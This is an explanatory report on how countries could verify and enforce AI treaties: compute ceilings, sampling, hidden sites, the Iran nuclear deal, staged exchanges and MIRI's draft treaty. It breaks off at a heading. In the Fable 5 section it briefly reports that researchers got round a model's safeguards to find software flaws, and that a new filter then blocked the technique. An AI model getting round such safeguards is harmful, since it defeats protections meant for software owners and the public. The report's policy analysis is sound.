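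*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a "mutually verified data center", which nobody has built. Both governments would inspect its hardware and software until satisfied that it ran only agreed checks and leaked nothing. Devices in ordinary data centres would record what the chips did. The operator could then send selected records to the shared centre in encrypted form, and the inspectors would receive only a result, such as "matches the declaration" or "does not match".

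Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever verify each other's chips well enough. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and such a change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

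In Cankaya's alternative, each government trusts only its own computers. Both governments' computers sit in an isolated room inside the operator's data centre, receive the same data and repeat the same work. A result leaves the room only if both sets of computers produce it, and the secret data never leaves the building. This avoids relying on chips that both governments trust, but every large data centre would need such a room, with guards, cameras and regular cable inspections. A shared data centre would need this protection in only one place, though it would be a very tempting target for spies.

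### How large a sample is enough?

Repeating all of a country's AI work would require as many chips as the original work did. Inspectors can repeat much less of it, because a cheater doesn't know which parts they will choose.

Suppose the operator divides its declared work into 10,000 segments, and 20 of them are false, meaning that the chips were really doing something else. If inspectors re-run 200 segments at random, they have a 98% chance of missing each false one and about a 67% chance of missing all 20 (0.98²⁰), so they find at least one about 33% of the time. If they re-run 1,000, the chance of missing all 20 falls to 12% (0.9²⁰), and they find at least one about 88% of the time. In the earlier game with a payoff of 5 for cheating and a penalty of 3, a 33% detection rate would be too low to deter cheating, but 88% would be high enough.

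Re-running 1,000 of the 10,000 segments means repeating a tenth of the work, which would occupy 100,000 chips in a country with a million. Smaller segments greatly reduce the computation needed. If the operator divides the same work into ten million segments, the false work fills 20,000 of them. Re-running 1,000 at random still has about an 86% chance of finding at least one of these, but it repeats only 0.01% of the work, which about 100 chips could handle. However, the operator has to save its progress far more often so that each segment has a recorded starting point.

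Larger violations are easier to find. In the example with a million chips, a whole secret training run up to the ceiling would fill about 8% of the year's segments, and 50 random checks would find at least one of those segments about 98% of the time. Small additions to a permitted run are harder to find, as is work at a site the inspectors don't know about.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Sampling can't reveal an undeclared site, because the site's work isn't among the declared segments. Inspectors who re-ran all 10,000 would confirm only that the declared work was genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the gateway proposal, explicitly leaves undeclared computing power outside its scope. Cankaya does the same in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, accepting that the problem is very important but expecting the solutions to be more political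 than technical.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. A government can hide chips in an old warehouse or divide them between several towns, but it still has to get them from somewhere. Tracking works best for chips made after the agreement begins. For older ones, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales, and some chips will have broken, been resold or been smuggled abroad. The inspectors' estimate would therefore have a margin of error, which might be large enough to hide a secret site.

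Intelligence agencies can look for other signs, such as unusual construction, large power connections and cooling equipment. They don't need the other side's permission to do this, so the search reveals only what spies and satellites can already find. But the agencies may not want to explain how they know about a site, and the accused government may then claim they invented the evidence.

Staff may also report a secret project, particularly a large one. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92%. If only 50 know, the chance falls to 22%, but a government would find it hard to build and run a frontier-scale data centre with so few people. The 0.5% rate is invented, and fear of punishment would probably lower it in an authoritarian country.

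No technique available today can prove that a large country has no hidden AI chips. Searches can only make it less likely that the country has enough of them to exceed the ceiling.

### Six layers of verification

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They divide verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work.
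2. Confirm that declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no other work.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

They then describe six "layers", each of which could eventually cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
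| On-chip security features | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Shows most about how chips are used | Needs chips that rivals can trust, and some insecure chips may need replacing |
| Off-chip network taps | Devices that both sides have checked intercept data passing between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
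| Off-chip analog sensors | Sensors measure power and other signals, while trusted computers repeat some of the work | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
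| National intelligence activities | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | May need no cooperation | Hard for others to verify, and more hostile |

The layers should be independent so that one mistake or trick does not defeat them all. Suppose each of the six has a 30% chance of detecting a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one detects it is about 88%. If they all rely on the same record, so that falsifying it defeats all six, the chance is still only 30%. In practice, the layers will be partly related. For example, if a government tells fewer people about a violation, whistleblower programmes and interviews both become weaker, and intelligence agencies have fewer potential informants.

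Adding layers of verification doesn't help much if they are all weak at the same task. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the task where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but find only 20% of hidden sites, a well-informed cheat will build a hidden site and have an 80% chance of escaping detection. Governments should therefore probably spend more on keeping track of chips before they pay for a fourth or fifth way of checking declared work.

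### How soon could this work?

The three main surveys appear to differ on how soon states could verify compliance. Harack and colleagues say states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, although most of the mechanisms in their report require years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. They say it will probably be possible to evade the three technical layers until there is substantial progress, which they don't put a date on.

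Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much access governments would allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors can do work that the technology isn't ready to do. Inspectors can count chips that can't yet report their location reliably, and can ask to see some of the code if power measurements are hard to interpret. They can also check that the cables between groups of chips are too slow for efficient joint training but fast enough for the chips to answer users' questions. Harack and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions, including that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. Their five-year figure is therefore the time needed for a system that governments could accept without opening their most sensitive sites to foreigners.

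The surveys are also not fully independent of one another. Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The surveys agree that the technical tools are unfinished, and this is still credible because people who work on these tools have little reason to understate their progress.

Engineers began testing parts of the system in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson used. The start-up Lucid Computing has put sensors and other equipment on racks of older H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's account comes from the builders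 and gives no detection rates. These pilots are tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be relatively easy to check, since a closed data centre uses very little power, but it would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Better verification would let data centres reopen for permitted work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include faster development of verification tools among the preparations the United States should make now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would be worthwhile.

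### What a training ceiling leaves unchecked

Even perfect verification of the ceiling would not show that a country had stopped making its AI more powerful. Researchers can find ways to train a better model with the same number of operations, often through small experiments that look like ordinary computing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained at the ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would be as capable as one that originally needed eight times as many operations. Rivals would have reason to worry even if the country had complied throughout. The parties would have to lower the ceiling regularly or restrict some research, and research restrictions would be extremely hard to check without reading scientists' notes and messages.

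Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would mean monitoring many more buildings and perhaps people's own computers. It would also require more precise measurements, because a small project can fall within a sensor's margin of error. Excluding smaller projects protects privacy, but a small model designed for a narrow military purpose could still be dangerous.

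Rules on how people use a model are also hard to check once copies spread, because inspectors may never find the computers that run them. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a well-guarded data centre and monitoring all the work there. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, since the model and the chips would both look legitimate.

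Intent is even harder to verify, because inspectors can test what a model can do but can't measure what a government plans to do with it. A model that designs proteins may help to make either medicines or weapons, and the training records could look the same until someone uses the results. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI weapons to be verifiable only to a limited extent even after five years of work, partly because armed forces won't want outside inspections. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify if it limits something inspectors can count, even when the parties' real concern is something else.

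### False alarms

A mismatch between the declaration and the repeated work can occur without cheating. Cankaya gives the examples of a cosmic ray changing a bit in a chip's memory and checking software misjudging an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but if they excuse every error, a cheat can always blame a malfunction.

A detector that performs well in a laboratory may be useless in a large data centre if nobody has time to investigate its false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. However, one alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and a real system would combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

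A good first response to a suspicious result is to repeat the check, because a random hardware error will probably disappear, while a false declaration should fail each time. If the problem remains, inspectors could run the segment on a different type of machine, then ask for the segments before and after it, then interview the engineers on duty. Each step reveals more, so the operator has reason to resolve the problem early. The parties should agree on these steps and their deadlines in advance, because a government under suspicion may otherwise argue about the procedure until the evidence is out of date.

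Refusing to cooperate can itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume a state is hiding a violation if it blocks them. An AI agreement could likewise require an operator to produce any selected record within, say, 48 hours. Losing a record would then be treated much like destroying it, so operators would have a strong reason to keep good backups. But the rule should allow for a few genuine losses, since a wrongly accused party may decide that restraint is no longer worthwhile.

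### When the party is a company

A government can check a company in its own country much more easily than it can check a foreign state. It can order the company to open its buildings, demand documents and protect employees who report violations. The company may also rent its chips from a cloud provider, whose bills record how much it used. Commercial chips with built-in security are also more useful for checking companies, since an AI developer usually can't alter the chip factory's designs, while a hostile government might be able to.

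Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares proposed rules for AI chips with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and record their sales, and the medicine remains cheap. Chip factories, buyers and data centres could follow similar rules without surveillance of ordinary people. The comparison works well for counting chips but less well for checking how they are used, because a pharmacist's records don't contain trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

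Companies mainly fear that their secrets will reach competitors, so a regulator can inspect every company and publish only whether each one complied. Fortune (2026) reports that AI laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance to confirm that a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Evaluators embedded in the companies could do some of this checking if they had access to training records as well as safety practices.

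Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power and information. A government that sees every company's training plans might favour a company it likes, or use the information for its own military projects. A regulator could reduce this danger by collecting only hashes and total chip use unless it had a specific reason to ask for more.

A foreign rival would have less reason to trust this arrangement. If the American government announced that OpenAI and Google had kept to the ceiling, China might suspect it of protecting American companies. Cankaya's design allows for this by treating a government and all its domestic companies as a single party that may be cheating. American regulators could collect most of the evidence, but Chinese inspectors would need to choose some of the samples themselves and confirm the results on computers they trusted.

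## Will a party that complies receive what it was promised?

The taps and sensors that engineers are testing for AI data centres could help show whether a country had kept to its ceiling, but not whether other countries had given it the money, access or protection they promised in return. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had the same gap. Inspectors reported regularly on what Iran was doing, but when the United States took back most of what it had promised, Iran could not trigger any penalty.

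### What each side gave

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. According to the American ambassador's summary in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98% of its enriched uranium, which had been enough for ten nuclear weapons. Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years (a weapon needs about 90%) and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) much wider access. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon, rose from two or three months to about a year.

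In return, the Security Council would end its sanctions, the EU would lift its restrictions on oil and banking, and the United States would stop punishing foreign companies for trading with Iran. The United States kept other sanctions, citing Iran's support for terrorism and its human rights record.

The main exchange happened on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps and the UN Security Council's old sanctions resolutions ended, according to a report to the Council (2016). But Iran had already sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and could not easily get it back. In return, it received permission to trade, which the other parties would have to maintain for years. Many foreign banks were still unwilling to handle Iranian payments. A commission of the parties could discuss Iran's complaints about sanctions, but no independent body measured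 whether banks were willing to handle the payments.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and had restored the American sanctions by November. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) notes that the IAEA reported on its inspections in February and May that year. Iran was still keeping to the main limits, but this did not stop the United States from restoring the sanctions.

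European governments wanted to keep their side of the Iran nuclear deal but largely failed. Their companies stopped trading with Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. Iran's national airline had ordered about 100 Airbus planes and received three. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel to get round American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, for medical supplies, before it closed in 2023. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if governments promise something that only private companies can deliver.

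Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits, relying on a clause that let it stop performing some or all of its commitments if sanctions returned. According to a later UN Security Council report, the remaining parties said in December 2020 that they still had to resolve problems with both the nuclear limits and the sanctions relief, and that they would respond positively if the United States came back. The United States did not come back, and by the following spring Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

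### How snapback avoided a veto

The deal gave the other side a much stronger remedy. Resolution 2231, with which the Security Council endorsed it, contains a procedure known as snapback:

1. A party to the deal tells the Council that it believes another party has significantly failed to perform.
2. A Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
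3. The Council has 30 days from the complaint to adopt that resolution.
4. If it doesn't, the old sanctions apply again automatically.

The UN Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran by vetoing them. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution, and Russia and China can't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

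Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the United States, Britain and France each had a guarantee against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no similar guarantee against them. It could have complained to the UN Security Council in 2018 that the United States had broken the deal, but the only penalty available was to restore the sanctions on Iran. The United States lost its own guarantee by leaving. When it tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members objected that it was no longer a party, and the UN did not restore them.

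Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (text in Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). Each proposal received four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 20 days before resolution 2231 was due to expire.

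Snapback couldn't remove the veto from later decisions. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the dispute has held up the choice of leaders for the Council's committees. According to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, the committee that should oversee the Iran sanctions is paralysed. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts on Iran (Press TV, 2026, *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*).

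### Who broke the deal?

Britain and France blamed Iran at a Council meeting in July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. The British representative cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation over six years. The French representative said that Iran had built up more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten nuclear devices, and that in June 2025 the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

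Iran argues that the United States broke the deal in 2018 and the Europeans failed to make up for the lost trade, so Iran was entitled to reduce its own compliance and the Europeans had no right to use snapback. It also points out that the United States and Israel have since bombed its nuclear sites. Its UN envoy said there had been up to 11 attacks on facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to El Balad's *إيران*. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter in which Iran maintains that Resolution 2231 and everything under it ended on 18 October 2025.

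The order of events supports Iran's claim that the United States broke the deal first. The United States stopped meeting its obligations while Iran was still complying, and the deal had a clause that allowed Iran to respond. But the Europeans are right that by 2025 Iran was far outside the limits. Enriching uranium to 60% had no convincing civilian purpose, and reducing inspectors' access also hurt parties that had stayed in the deal.

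The collapse has left the countries that wanted inspections knowing much less. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the July meeting that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities and believed this could not be restored. In October the agency still couldn't verify the state of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which it had put at 440.9 kg (Davar's *יו"ר סבא"א* (2026)).

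### The argument over Libya

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within months it sent centrifuge parts and weapon designs to the United States. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Libya still thought it had received too little in return, and in late 2009 it held back its last highly enriched uranium for about a month in protest.

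In 2011, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government said the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Others reply that Libya was years away from a bomb and that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt. The bargain probably didn't cause the intervention, but NATO would have been much more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed Libya. A government considering a similar bargain may care more about losing that deterrent than about what Western leaders intended in 2003.

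### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A state that gave up frontier AI could receive several things in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer, lists money, access to American models, military protection and a role in decisions about AI. It distinguishes benefit-sharing, which doesn't significantly change the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power-sharing, which does. Giving hospitals cheap access to a model would be benefit-sharing, while handing over a copy of a frontier model's weights, or a veto over how the United States uses its most advanced systems, would be power-sharing. The line is blurred because a very large payment that the giver can't take back may also shift power.

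The essay suggests that the United States could limit its own risk by offering models one to three generations old, restricting what they will answer, slowing them down, or providing them over the internet so that it could end access at any time. Each of these makes the offer less attractive to a country that doubts American promises. The essay also discusses whether benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might worry that the United States would later break the agreement, keep control of the technology and leave China with little in return.

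Power-sharing is more believable because the recipient already holds what it was promised. If a model would run only when American and Chinese officials each entered a key, the United States could not remove the Chinese veto just by changing its mind, though it might try to build another model without the lock. A copy of the weights is even harder to take back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The same would largely be true if they gave the weights to a foreign government.

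The main drawback for the giver is that it cannot take the model weights back. In 1967 Iran started up a research reactor that the United States had supplied under the Atoms for Peace programme. A revolution in 1979 brought a hostile government to power, and that government kept the reactor. A state that received model weights could remove the safeguards or use the model to help build a better one, which might defeat the purpose of the ceiling. The recipient's share of power might still not last, because it would need chips to run the model, and a model from 2026 may be of little use in 2030.

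### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could end foreign access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

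Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. It also offered the government earlier access to future models for testing. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

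The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Allies got no exemption. The Next Web (2026) reports that Britain asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". The European Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

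The American order restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 is only a partial test of promised access. No country had given up its own AI in return for the model, so the United States didn't break a treaty, and it might hesitate longer if it had signed one. Anthropic's older models also kept working. But the order took effect within hours, and Anthropic had to obey even though it disagreed. An American developer can therefore keep a promise of access only while the American government allows it. Switching to another American supplier might not have helped for long, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

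Foreign users may also have benefited because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. American customers lost access too, which probably gave the government more reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. If such controls become common, the next suspension could leave Americans unaffected and last much longer.

### Four ways to secure delivery

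A restrained party can arrange the exchange so that it depends less on the supplier's goodwill.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in stages | Russian reactor fuel for Ukraine's warheads in the 1990s | Either side can stop after a missed delivery | Offers no protection after the last stage |
| Simultaneous exchange | American cash for Iran as it freed American prisoners in January 2016 | Neither side has to go first | Works only for things that change hands once |
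| Assets held by a third party | Iranian money at the Bank of England until American hostages left Iran in 1981 | Neither side can keep both halves of the bargain | The holder may give in to pressure |
| Capacity in the recipient's territory | A data centre that the supplier builds in the recipient's country | The supplier can't simply order it to close | The recipient may misuse it, and it needs new parts |

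Third parties are most useful when they hold an asset briefly. In 1981 the Bank of England received about $8 billion of Iran's money, and most of it was released or put towards Iran's debts once Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel a few weeks later, American officials said they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. Any country that held AI chips in escrow could come under similar pressure to withhold them.

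A data centre in the recipient's own country is harder for the supplier to withhold, provided the recipient's engineers can confirm that it has no hidden off switch. But it loses value as better chips appear. If its value halves every two years, a site worth $3 billion today will be worth $750 million in four years. The recipient would then need replacement chips, and would again depend on the supplier's promise to provide them.

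### A staged exchange in numbers

Suppose a country agrees to destroy 80,000 AI chips in four stages, and a supplier agrees to build it four data centres for running approved models. Each batch of 20,000 chips is worth $2 billion to the country, and its destruction is worth $3 billion to the supplier. Each data centre costs the supplier $2 billion and is worth $3 billion to the country. (All these figures are invented.) Every stage has three steps:

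1. The country switches off 20,000 chips and inspectors seal them. The lost work costs the country $0.1 billion.
2. The supplier hands over a data centre.
3. Inspectors destroy the sealed chips.

If the supplier doesn't deliver, the country can break the seals and restart the chips. If the country takes the data centre but keeps the chips, the supplier builds no more. The table shows each side's overall gain or loss, in billions of dollars, if the other cheats at that stage. In the last column, the supplier provides remote access instead of data centres, then cuts off all access after inspectors destroy that stage's chips, before the country has used it much.

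| Stage | Country, if the supplier withholds the data centre | Supplier, if the country keeps the chips | Country, if the supplier cuts off remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −2 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1 | −4.2 |
| 3 | +1.7 | 0 | −6.3 |
| 4 | +2.6 | +1 | −8.4 |

If both sides keep their word, the country ends up $3.6 billion ahead and the supplier $4 billion ahead. In a single exchange, whichever side went first could lose about $8 billion. If the exchange is split into stages and the supplier provides data centres, neither side can lose more than $2 billion. If the supplier provides remote access instead, the country's possible loss grows at every stage, because the supplier can withdraw everything at once.

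The supplier gains nothing by withholding a data centre, since the country would then keep its chips. The country has more reason to cheat. At the start of stage 2, it would gain another $2.7 billion by finishing the exchange, but $2.9 billion by taking the next data centre and keeping its remaining chips. By stage 4, cheating would bring it $2 billion more than complying. The supplier could remove this incentive by promising spare parts and model updates worth more than $2 billion, and withholding them if the country kept its chips. If the supplier later broke this promise, the country would still have the four data centres.

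The country gives up more than money, because its researchers may leave and rebuilding a frontier programme could take years. One solution is to keep the last batch of chips sealed until the supplier has delivered everything it owes. Iran had a similar option because it had stored many of its centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. The supplier would have to accept that the country could restart 20,000 chips, but the country would still have something to withhold. Ukraine had no such leverage after its last warhead was removed.

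## What can be done when a party breaks the agreement?

A country that has kept some of its AI chips under seal can restart them if its partner stops doing what it promised. Other responses range from asking for an explanation to bombing a data centre. Any response protects the party that kept to the agreement only if it works within the breakout time, which is the time the violator needs to gain an advantage that the others can no longer undo.

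### From a complaint to an airstrike

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the main ways states could respond to a serious violation, including breaking the agreement in return, imposing export controls or sanctions, withdrawing promised benefits or protection, and launching cyber or military attacks. It does not settle how states should respond. The speeds and costs in this table are rough judgements based on past cases.

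| Response | Who decides | How fast it works | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party can ask | Days, if the treaty sets deadlines | Very little, though the violator may learn what the others know |
| Suspending one's own duties | The injured party, or all the others together | Normally at least three months in law | It gives up the restraint it wanted, and the race may resume |
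| Cutting off chips or other trade | The supplying countries | Days for new deliveries, years for chips already installed | Lost sales and possible retaliation |
| Sanctions | Each government, or the UN Security Council | Days or weeks to adopt, often years to have an effect | Lost trade and higher prices |
| Sabotage | One government, in secret | Hours, after preparation that may take years | Exposure and retaliation |
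| Force | One government or a coalition | Hours or days after the decision | Lives, and perhaps a wider war |

Consultation can settle honest misunderstandings, such as whether a particular experiment counted as training. But it also needs a deadline and a next step if the other party doesn't respond, as Ukraine's unanswered requests for consultation after 2014 show.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (reprinted by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law) allows parties to end or suspend a treaty after a material breach. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run above an AI ceiling would qualify, but a late report about moving some chips probably would not. In a two-party treaty, the other party may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a larger treaty,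 the other parties can do this by unanimous agreement. A single party can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of the ceiling probably would.

A party that wants to suspend a treaty normally has to give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. If the accused party objects, the two have to look for a peaceful settlement. An AI treaty could replace these rules with a faster procedure.

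Acting too early is also risky. In May 1992 Hungary terminated a treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted prematurely, since the breach began only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river, five months after the termination. By the same reasoning, a country that saw a rival building an enormous data centre might have to wait until illegal training started before terminating an AI treaty, unless the treaty also banned the preparations.

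Governments can also be slow to use their rights. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile. Withdrawal let the United States build similar weapons but did not remove the Russian ones.

The threat to resume AI development may not be believable either. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme only if the strategic value it would recover outweighs the extra cost and risk of catastrophe. In the worked example, the value is 1.2 and the cost and risk total 0.8, so the country restarts. But a government that agreed to a pause because it thought racing could kill everyone might put the risk much higher, in which case its rival could cheat and expect no response.

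A government can stop chip deliveries quickly. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its H20 chips to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. But chips already in China kept working, so a cut-off does little against a violator that has enough chips for its next training run.

Sanctions can take a long time to work, even when they are adopted quickly. The UN Security Council imposed them on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea has tested five more nuclear weapons since then.

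Sabotage and military force can destroy equipment. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. But it took years to develop and spread to computers in other countries. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after which inspectors lost track of much of the nuclear material.

### The MIRI agreement

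The most detailed plan for handling violations of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a 15-article draft treaty that would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades.

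The draft's limits are much lower than the ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier examples:

- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved techniques.
- Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations.
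- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ operations.
- Within 120 days, each country moves every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites.

The draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues expect that, without this ban, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would keep falling by a factor of three each year.

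The parties would form a coalition with an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, that would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A party that suspects a breach would follow these steps:

1. It notifies the accused party and the coalition. The accused party must acknowledge this within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
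2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the party can ask the Council to investigate or to order a challenge inspection of a suspected site.
3. If the Council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

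The draft allows five days for an explanation, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it sets no deadline for the Council's decisions, and the consensus rule lets China or the United States veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it broke the agreement. The procedure could therefore work against most countries but would be weakest against the two most able to build superintelligence. Those two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, although the technical body must give both of them everything it learns.

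MIRI's other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, removes this veto. Its 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. This would make it easier to inspect a powerful country but harder to persuade one to join. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that it reflects who holds power over AI.

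### Protective Actions and withdrawal

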